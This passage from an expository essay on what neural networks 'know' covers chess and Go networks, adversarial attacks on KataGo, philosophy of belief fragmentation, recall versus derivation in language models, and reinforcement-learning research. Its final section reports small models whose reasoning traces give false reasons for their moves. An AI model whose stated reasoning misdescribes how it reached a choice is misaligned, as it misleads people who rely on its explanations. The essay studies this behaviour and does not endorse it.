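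A middle layer could find the right move by luck. Early layers favour captures, and in the f1 puzzle the queen's capture is already the top move after layer 0, at 45.7%, followed by three other queen captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square where the third move lands again had an unusually large effect, and probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, cutting the single connection in head L12H12 that carries information back from the third move lowered the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was contributing to the little support the capture still had.

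It is harder to say how often look-ahead produced the middle layers' answer. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, and cutting the head's other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8%. They treat the first figure as a lower bound because the information can also travel by other routes. Even so, a simpler preference for checks and captures could have been enough in many of the puzzles.

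In the forgotten puzzles, neither the network's policy output nor its value output indicates the win from the puzzle position, but the value output usually does one move later. For the puzzle position, the value output gives the solver on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the winning move, the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. This does not contradict the policy output, because those ratings come from separate forward passes on later positions.

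### Steering the network away from safe moves

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still on top after the attention step of the last layer. The only remaining step in that layer, a feed-forward calculation on each square, then displaces it. To find out what this late change favours, Sandmann and colleagues took concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and threats. For a concept $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated

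$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

where $s$ is the present position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives the move. The result is the average change in the concept if one picks moves according to that layer. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to attacking moves.

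They tested whether caution causes the mistakes, which a correlation alone couldn't show, by changing the network's caution directly. They found the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted some of it at layer 13 on all 64 squares. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, and failed 129 it had solved before. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they hadn't used to choose the setting. Random directions had far smaller effects.

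Steering might work by making the network more aggressive in general, rather than by uncovering an answer it had already computed. The winning move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so almost any push towards such moves would help. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to uncover. Against this, Sandmann and colleagues found that three of their four safety concepts steer the network better than the concepts' association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. When they steered at layer 2, about three quarters of the right move's gain in the recovered puzzles arose in the final layer, so early steering worked mostly by weakening the override.

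They acknowledge that they haven't explained how the weights implement the preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal experiments on only one. Stockfish's concepts also may not match the features the network uses. They can't tell whether the cause is specific to chess, to this type of transformer, or to neural networks more generally.

Leela's training search puts 93.1% of its visits on the winning move in these puzzles, so the network's preference for safe play isn't simply a fault in what training rewards. Safe play probably works well in the positions the network trained on, and the habit carries over to these rarer ones.

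Search usually corrects the mistake, but the override means that the correction takes more computation. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with its normal policy and again with a policy read from layer 13, leaving the value output unchanged. The table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the winning move.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
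| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Leela would not play better without its last layer. In the tournament, layer 13 was about 600 points weaker than the whole network. The normal policy starts at zero on the puzzles because the researchers chose ones that it fails.

The search succeeds because the value output rates most of the positions as won once the winning move has been played. The training search missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those, the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search soon switched to other moves.

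### When the network and the search are wrong together

The same failure has much larger consequences in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network playing without search.

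The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. Often the estimate doesn't drop until one move before the capture, when nothing can save the group.

More search helped KataGo much less than it helped in the chess puzzles. The adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% against a million positions and 72% against ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

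KataGo's search relies on its value output to judge the positions it reaches. If that output rates the ring as safe both now and ten moves later, defending the ring doesn't raise a move's value in the search, and backing up more of these values reinforces the mistake. The search detects the danger only when it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the values to change, and by then it may be too late to save the ring.

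The contrast with Leela is partly due to how the researchers found their cases. Sandmann and colleagues picked puzzles that the network fails on its own, whether or not a search would solve them. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against KataGo with larger and larger searches, up to 131,072 positions, so it learned to reach positions where the search fails too. Neither result shows how often such mistakes occur in ordinary games.

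Leela Zero makes the same mistake as KataGo. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The same player also beat both programs when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both. Wu suspects that the network counts eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, a partial count could travel all the way around and be added again, so the network would count eyes that the group doesn't have. Because groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe in the training games, whatever surrounds them, the network would rate the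 ring as almost certainly safe. Wu found the same misjudgement in four independently trained programs, which would make sense if their networks had all learned this kind of shortcut.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the ring shape itself matters. They compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. This is consistent with Wu's proposal but doesn't test it, because nobody has shown that those channels count eyes.

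In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. By the following May, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two further rounds. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions. KataGo then trained on positions from that attack, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions. KataGo learned to handle the particular attacks it had trained on, and the training probably made new attacks harder to find, but KataGo didn't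 gain a general understanding of rings.

### Whether an overridden answer counts as knowledge

KataGo's case is fairly easy to describe because, until shortly before the capture, no part of the program contains the information that the ring is in danger. KataGo would count as having that information only at Newell's knowledge level, which ignores limits on computation, because the danger follows from the rules. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that KataGo falsely believes its ring is safe. This attribution is about as useful in practice as the remark about the chess program and its queen, since the person who beat KataGo could rely on the program to leave the ring undefended.

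The accounts disagree more sharply about the forgotten puzzles. An opponent using the intentional stance would say that Leela's network doesn't know about the mate on f1, because without search it moves the queen to c8. Cummins would ask for a representation that can serve as a premise and is open to evidence. The activations represent the later move, and they change when the board does. The rest of the network also uses them, as the fall from 5.8% to 1.0% shows. So they serve as a premise of sorts, but the final layers give more weight to something else.

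Kirsh's measure gives an odd result here, because the right answer takes less computation to reach than the wrong answer that the network finally outputs. The right answer, a capture, is readable after layer 12, where it has a probability of 88.3%. But only a researcher with the logit lens can read it there. The program has no operation that reads out an answer at layer 12, and the program's own knowledge depends on what the program can reach.

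Reliability also counts against the middle layers. Anyone who credits layer 12 with knowing about the mate has to explain why its choice counts as knowledge here, when a player who followed that layer would be about 900 points weaker than the full network. The final layers often improve on what they receive, and they cannot distinguish this puzzle from the cases where they do.

It is probably most accurate to say that the network computed the winning line but didn't know that the capture was the move to play when it could examine only one position. This also explains why its wrong answer differs from plain ignorance, because a small change to the activations, or examining a few more positions, can get it to play the winning move.

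### Information for one purpose and not another

Philosophers have described similar divisions in people. Stalnaker argued that a person's state of belief may consist of several parts, each coherent in itself, that guide different actions. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop the idea with the example of a telephone book. A book sorted by number contains the same entries as one sorted by name, but anyone trying to find out whose number they have needs the one sorted by number. Memory can work the same way. Their character Jack can say at once where his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H.

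Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table. Each row names a condition, such as being asked for a name, and lists the information the person can immediately use in that condition. In one of their cases, a patient with brain damage can't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but she can use the angle to turn the card correctly when asked to post it through the slot. Similarly, Leela's network usually has the information that a sacrifice wins when it judges the resulting position, but lacks it when it chooses the move.

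Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also have a formal reason for dividing beliefs up. Suppose a person has a single degree of confidence $q$ in each statement, and is never less confident in an obvious consequence than in the statement it follows from. Then for a chain of statements in which each obviously implies the next,

$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n).$$

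The person must be at least as confident in $A_n$ as in $A_1$, even if getting from one to the other takes a long proof. A single set of confidences that respects all the obvious steps must therefore also respect conclusions that are far from obvious. Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving each row of the table its own set of probabilities. A competent reasoner has every obvious step in some row, but doesn't need to have them all in the same row.

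In their model, thinking changes the table, because when someone attends to a new statement, the logical facts this makes obvious become available in the other rows too. A search does something similar when it backs up the value of a new position, but this changes only the search tree, not the policy output.

A table can list what Leela has in each component and at each budget for the f1 puzzle. The first five rows use the probabilities that Sandmann and colleagues report. The search rows come from the selection rule in the two-move example, with the same constant and treatment of ties, so the real engine may need a slightly different number of positions.

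| Component and condition | Budget | What it has about the capture on f1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy read after layer 12 | Part of one forward pass | Top move, 88.3% |
| Policy read after layer 13 | Slightly more of that pass | Top move, 30.6% |
| Final policy output | One pass | Fourth choice, 5.8% |
| Value output, present position | The same pass | No sign of a win: 96.0% chance of losing |
| Value output, position after the capture | One more pass, once the move is on the board | 99.8% chance of winning |
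| Search tree | 5 positions | Contains the win, but the program still moves the queen to c8 |
| Search tree | 6 positions | The program plays the capture |

The search first tries the three moves that the policy ranks above the capture, and the value output rates each of them as almost certainly lost. The fifth position is the one after the capture. All four moves then have one visit each, and the tie goes to the queen's retreat. The sixth position also follows the capture, so the capture now has the most visits.

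Elga and Rayo wouldn't accept every row, because they don't intend the rows of an access table to match the parts of a mind, and their conditions are situations in which the agent has to choose something. Leela never chooses a move directly from layer 12, so a strict access table would leave out the rows for the middle layers, including the overridden answer. Those rows are useful for inspecting or repairing the network, but the rows for the final policy and the search are enough to predict the program's play.

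### Whether the table says what the system believes

One could object that a table like this only lists what happens under various conditions. Someone who asks whether Leela believes the capture wins gets seven answers to a yes-or-no question. The table could also grow without limit, with a separate row for each puzzle and budget, until it explained nothing.

Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a system believes whatever appears in at least one row. This rule would be much too generous for Leela. In the f1 puzzle, Leela would believe that Black is winning because of one row and that Black is losing because of another. Requiring the information to appear in every row would be too strict, because people sometimes can't recall things they plainly believe. For example, someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may still be quite sure that "dreamt" is a word and know how to spell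 it.

They reply that belief depends on the table as a whole. Following Schwitzgebel, they associate a belief with a cluster of dispositions, and they think it appropriate to attribute the belief if the table predicts enough of them. Without search, Leela would rate the position after the capture as won but wouldn't play the capture, which is too little to count as belief. With a budget of several hundred positions, it very probably plays the capture and keeps to it, so attributing the belief is reasonable. The rule doesn't specify how many dispositions are enough, and at an intermediate budget of five positions there may be no definite answer.

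The table is also more informative than a verdict of "confused". Elga and Rayo imagine one witness who picks bearded men out of police line-ups but describes a beardless man to a sketch artist, and another who does the opposite. Both are confused about the beard, but a detective would need to know which is which. Similarly, a chess network whose policy favours a winning move but whose value output rates the resulting position as lost is as divided as Leela on the f1 puzzle. More search leads Leela towards the right move but would tend to lead this other network away from it.

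Elga and Rayo want the table's rows to be fine enough to account for most of what the agent does, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A table for the forgotten puzzles meets this standard fairly well, because a few rows describe thousands of them: the policy misses the sacrifice, the value output rates the position after it as winning, and a modest search finds the sacrifice.

A table of this kind handles differences of amount less well. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a poor chess player who overlooks a mate in two. An explanation of the mate would contain only facts the player already had, so the player's problem is access rather than ignorance. But Schwarz considers fragmentation a crude model of this problem, because people can often combine two or three facts and fail with seven or eight. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*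 likewise distinguishes dividing beliefs into fragments from an approach based on how representations are processed. Adding search budgets to the table partly addresses Schwarz's point, since it records how much combining the program has to do.

KataGo's value output misjudges nearly every position the search evaluates, so its problem goes beyond failing to combine the information it has. The answers in its table therefore agree at search budgets from one position to millions. A reader who took agreement between a system's parts as a sign of knowledge would trust KataGo most in the positions where it is about to lose.

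## Telling recall from derivation in language models that reason

Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash names the wrong man as the 10th king of Nepal when it has to answer at once, but gives the right name, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev, when it writes a reasoning trace first. Similarly, a language model may get the product of two six-digit numbers wrong when it answers at once, but get it right if it first writes out the multiplication. In both cases the correct answer appears only after run-time computation. But no one could work out the king's name by reasoning alone, so it was probably already in the weights. The product probably wasn't, and the model had to calculate it.

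Whether a model recalled or derived an answer matters to anyone who wants to know what its weights hold. A model that recalled the answer already had something like a dispositional belief, while one that derived it had only a disposition to believe. Researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its weights, without documents or tools, its parametric knowledge.

### Testing whether a fact is in the weights

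A model that can't name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these failures. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each, and graded more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

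The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact probably appeared in training. They give the model the Wikipedia passage containing the fact, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a direct question that replaces the last sentence. It has to respond without reasoning, because it might otherwise infer the answer from other facts. The researchers ran each task eight times, and a fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right on at least one task.

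To count as knowing a fact, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time, this time without the passage. Two questions follow the order of the passage ("where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("who played their first gig there?"). A fact therefore counts as encoded after a single success, but as unknown if the model fails any one of the four questions. Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact once proves that it is stored, whereas real knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. This asymmetry also means that part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions.

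Language models encode many facts that they fail to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of the facts, but fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model does not encode falls from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, but a growing share of the remaining errors involves facts that the model has encoded and can't recall.

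Rare facts are also mostly encoded but harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reversed questions are harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but not in multiple-choice form. The models can recognise the connection in both directions, so it must be in the weights, but they can't always produce it.

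Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly, but only 5–15% of the facts it had not encoded (the paper also gives this range as 5–20%). If the models were mainly deriving answers, one might expect encoding to matter less.

Calderon and colleagues admit that this argument has a gap. A model that never stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer that fact, so derivation would fail too. They rely instead on the questions taking only one step. They also considered whether reasoning simply makes answers more varied, so that more of them are right by chance. But in the models trained to reason, reasoning made the answers to a question more consistent.

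The encoding test can overcount or undercount the facts a model has stored. A hundred words of context may let a model guess a fact it never stored, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. A model may also have stored a fact that neither task brings out, which could account for some of the 5–15%.

### What a trace adds to recall

It is less obvious why writing several hundred words should help a model recall a name. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues studied this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions from two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

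Their measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ samples. At $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy, while at $k = 100$ it also counts questions that the model rarely answers correctly. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both collections, often by more at high $k$ than at low, and nearly doubled the score for one model. The gap remained at $k = 100$, so the reasoning trace does more than raise the odds of answers that the model would have produced within 100 samples without it.

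Unlike Calderon and colleagues, they don't separately test whether a fact is encoded. They infer that the right answer must come from something stored, because the weights are the same in both modes, the model has no documents to consult, and about 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one step. Reasoning helped no more on the questions labelled as complex than on the simple ones, but there were too few complex questions for this to be conclusive.

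They then tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is that the extra tokens give the network more forward passes, whatever the tokens mean. To test this, they replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, then the benefit shrank.

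Filler never recovered the full benefit of reasoning, so the content must matter too. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in each trace, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked much better than filler of the same length. In the Nepal case, the trace listed the kings in order. The model still named the tenth king correctly when he was removed from the list, but it named the seventh when filler replaced the list.

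The researchers compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to retrieve. This is risky because the model supplies its own cues, and some of them are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces whose checked facts were all true led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, while traces with at least one false fact did so 26.4% of the time. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question and found a smaller gap.

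False cues probably cause false answers, but nobody tested this by inserting a false fact into an otherwise unchanged trace. A trace that has begun to go wrong for some other reason could produce both the false cue and the false answer.

The Nepal example also shows that recall and derivation can mix. Most people asked for the 17th letter of the alphabet have to recite and count until they reach Q. They remember the sequence but work out that Q is the 17th letter. Similarly, a model that recites nine kings and then produces the next may recall Birendra's name from a stored succession and work out that he was the 10th king, without having stored that fact.

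### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

A year before, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had found a more extreme separation between having a fact and stating it. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions, such as who made a certain vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured knowledge by ranking. Any method that gives each candidate answer a score can be rated by

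$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

Some of the scores used only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations as it processed a question together with an answer.

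One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Ranking the answers by probability put the right one higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

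Across the three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and the researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it.

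The probe result shows that the model's activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong answers the model tends to give. That takes information about the particular fact, or at least about which answers suit such questions, and the model's ordinary way of producing answers fails to use it. The result doesn't show that the model knew these answers perfectly and couldn't get them out, because the researchers supplied the right answer and the probe never had to find it. Similarly, the two-move program evaluates the position after R correctly when it is given that position.

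Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may often be knowledge that a model can recall when the prompt supplies the right context. The finding that reasoning raises pass@k supports this view, since a reasoning trace is context that the model writes for itself.

Training can improve access too. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, by rewarding it for reasoning its way to right answers on trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same collection, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a different collection. The model had seen neither set of test questions, so better access seems a likelier explanation than new facts. The traces hardly changed, growing from 94 tokens to 107 on average. Where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, it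 often just wrote the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt remark that the right reasoning for recall is whatever retrieves the memory, even if it doesn't look like reasoning to a human reader.

We can combine these tests to judge a single answer. If the model completes the source passage correctly without reasoning, it has the fact stored, and a trace it needed for the plain question helped it recall that fact. If filler works as well as the real trace, the written steps did not derive the answer, though the network may still have derived it without writing the steps out. If the answer depends on particular statements in the trace and follows from them, it is better described as derived. The product of two six-digit numbers passes this last test easily, because changing one intermediate digit should change the result.

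### Whether training adds solutions or makes rare ones common

Reinforcement learning, which makes solutions that pass an automatic check more likely, has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where most answers can be worked out step by step. Researchers have argued about whether the trained model solves problems that the original, or base, model could not, or only succeeds more often on problems the base model already solved sometimes.

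Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

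An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. On a single attempt, average success rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

A right final answer can be luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid throughout. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the trained model's abilities come from the base model and don't go beyond it. Distillation, in which a model learns from traces written by a stronger one,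 did raise the whole curve.

Some later results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses more run-time computation to choose what to sample from a base model, without further training. Its method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kinds of task used in reinforcement learning, and sometimes did better on others.

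The fall at high $k$ has another explanation, however. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training usually draws about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and the chance of succeeding within 256 attempts is

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1.$$

Once a problem's pass@256 is at its maximum, further training on it can't raise that score, but it keeps concentrating the model on a few solutions. In one experiment, most of the training went to such problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the data, success on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on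 a wrong approach before the model finds a right one.

The total number of problems a model can solve may therefore fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

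Gains from reinforcement learning are larger on less familiar tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) concerns a model that writes formal specifications for computer programs. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by taking many actions, the best of 2 attempts after training beat the best of 16 before. Sixteen is a small number of attempts, though, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than that to catch up.

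*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) confirms that training on successes can't directly reach problems the model never solves, because a batch in which every attempt fails gives the training nothing to reinforce. Mixing in easier problems overcame this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes another method, rewarding programs at first for each test they pass and only later for passing all of them. On tasks where the original model had a pass@k of zero, the trained model came to solve nearly every problem.

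*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that both camps could accept. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution in about one attempt in 1,250. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model completes the solution in more than one attempt in three, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

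Much of the dispute depends on what "could already solve" means. A base model that fails 256 times may still have a small chance of success, since a model with a 1% success rate fails all 256 attempts about one time in thirteen. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. A high pass@k shows that sampling can produce a solution, but not that the base model knew it, since the model may be unable to pick it out from its other samples.

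Reinforcement learning often changes a model's weights in ways that affect how easily it reaches a derivation more than which steps it can take. Recall looks rather similar in the study of Nepal's kings, except that the reasoning trace raised pass@k even at large $k$, without additional training.

### A proof found on the third day

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has found, so open mathematical problems remove one difficulty in telling recall from derivation. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November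 2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

On the first day, the model may well have known most of the definitions, standard techniques and earlier partial results needed for the proof. On Newell's account, it also knew the theorem, but so did every mathematician who had tried and failed to prove it.

The model may even have believed on the first day that the conjecture was true, just as mathematicians are often confident of statements they can't prove. But that belief would not be knowledge of a proof, and a probe that detected it in the activations would not have found a proof.

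A more modest claim, which includes the time budget, is that on the first day the system was able to reach a proof given about three days of computation. One success shows that this was possible but doesn't give a success rate. To call it knowledge within a three-day budget, we would want to see the system's results on comparable problems, including those it doesn't solve.

Luck matters less on the third day. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Lean, a program that checks every step, has certified the proof, and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The check makes the result reliable, however unlikely the search was to find the proof.

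If nobody retrained the model during the run, its weights were the same on the third day as on the first, so the proof was in the text produced during the run. One could test how close the model was to the proof on the first day by giving a fresh copy the main idea and timing how long it takes to finish. If the copy finished within minutes, the model would have lacked little except that idea, but if it still took a day, the remaining steps would also have been hard. Later models will probably be trained on the published proof, so the test would measure their recall instead.

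### Search trees inside reasoning traces

In MCTS, the tree is a record of the search because the program chooses its move from the numbers in the tree. A language model doesn't have to use what it writes in the same way, so the trace of a long run may not show how the model reached its result, even when the result appears there.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined this in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board and try to line up four. They held a tournament of 27 language models and could read the full reasoning traces of 14. They had another model, GPT-5, turn each of 9,696 traces from those 14 into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned. On a separate set of traces, GPT-5's trees closely matched trees that people had drawn.

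The trees look like search, because models that wrote larger ones won more games, and gpt-oss-120b wrote larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. But the trees were shallow, with their deepest lines averaging 1.8 moves, counting both players, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. Considering more candidate moves was associated with winning, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference after controlling for the number of candidates.

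To see how the models used their trees, the researchers compared several rules for predicting the chosen move. One rule evaluated the positions at the ends of the lines and passed the values back by minimax. Another evaluated only the position right after the first move. This first-move rule predicted the choice better for every model they could fit. In the turns where only one of the two rules was right, the first-move rule was right 1,236 times and the minimax rule 512 times. A third rule could give deeper positions any weight from none to full, and its fitted weight was almost none.

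The researchers also edited the traces of three models and let each model choose its move again. Removing the closing paragraphs, where the model states its decision, changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Removing all discussion of the chosen move as well changed it in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns, depending on the model. Removing the longest discussion of a rejected move instead changed it in about 1% at most. So the traces affect the choice. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the move changed in between 2.5% and 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper lines as well made almost no further difference.

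This is good evidence that the final choice doesn't depend on the deeper lines still being in the text, but it may understate how much those lines contributed. A model might work through a long line, find that the move wins, and then mention this in a paragraph about the move, which would preserve the result after the deeper text was removed. In many positions the deeper lines may also just confirm the first impression. And four-in-a-row is only one game, unfamiliar to most models, so they may have reason not to rely on their predictions of distant positions.

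The models still picked the same move in 40–68% of turns after all discussion of it was deleted from the traces. They must have been able to reach it from the board and the remaining text, so they did not always need the deleted paragraphs to choose it.

### Traces that misdescribe the board

A trace can also give a false reason for a good move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to play tic-tac-toe and write out their reasoning. In one position, X could win at once by taking the centre and completing the middle row. One model took the centre, but in its trace it justified the move by a win along a diagonal that already contained an O.

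Two further traces are weaker evidence than they look. In one, O is to move, and the trace contains a plan to force a win and a false description of the board. The move counts as optimal only because X threatens to win in both of the two empty squares, so O loses whatever it plays. In the second, the trace mentions only one empty square when there are six, but four of the six moves are equally good, so a player who chose at random would often do as well. These are also selected examples from small models, and Nagar and Tan don't measure how often such traces occur.

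Their other experiments show more about how the model chooses moves. The strongest model chose a best move in 77.1% of the positions it had not trained on and 78.7% of those it had, so it had not just memorised boards. A model that worked moves out from the rules should also choose corresponding moves when the board is rotated or reflected. In pairs of such boards with a single best move, the strongest model did so only about 60% of the time. Together, these results fit neither recall of stored positions nor derivation from the rules. The model seems to rely on cues that often point to a good move, and its choice may not have depended on the reasons given in its trace.

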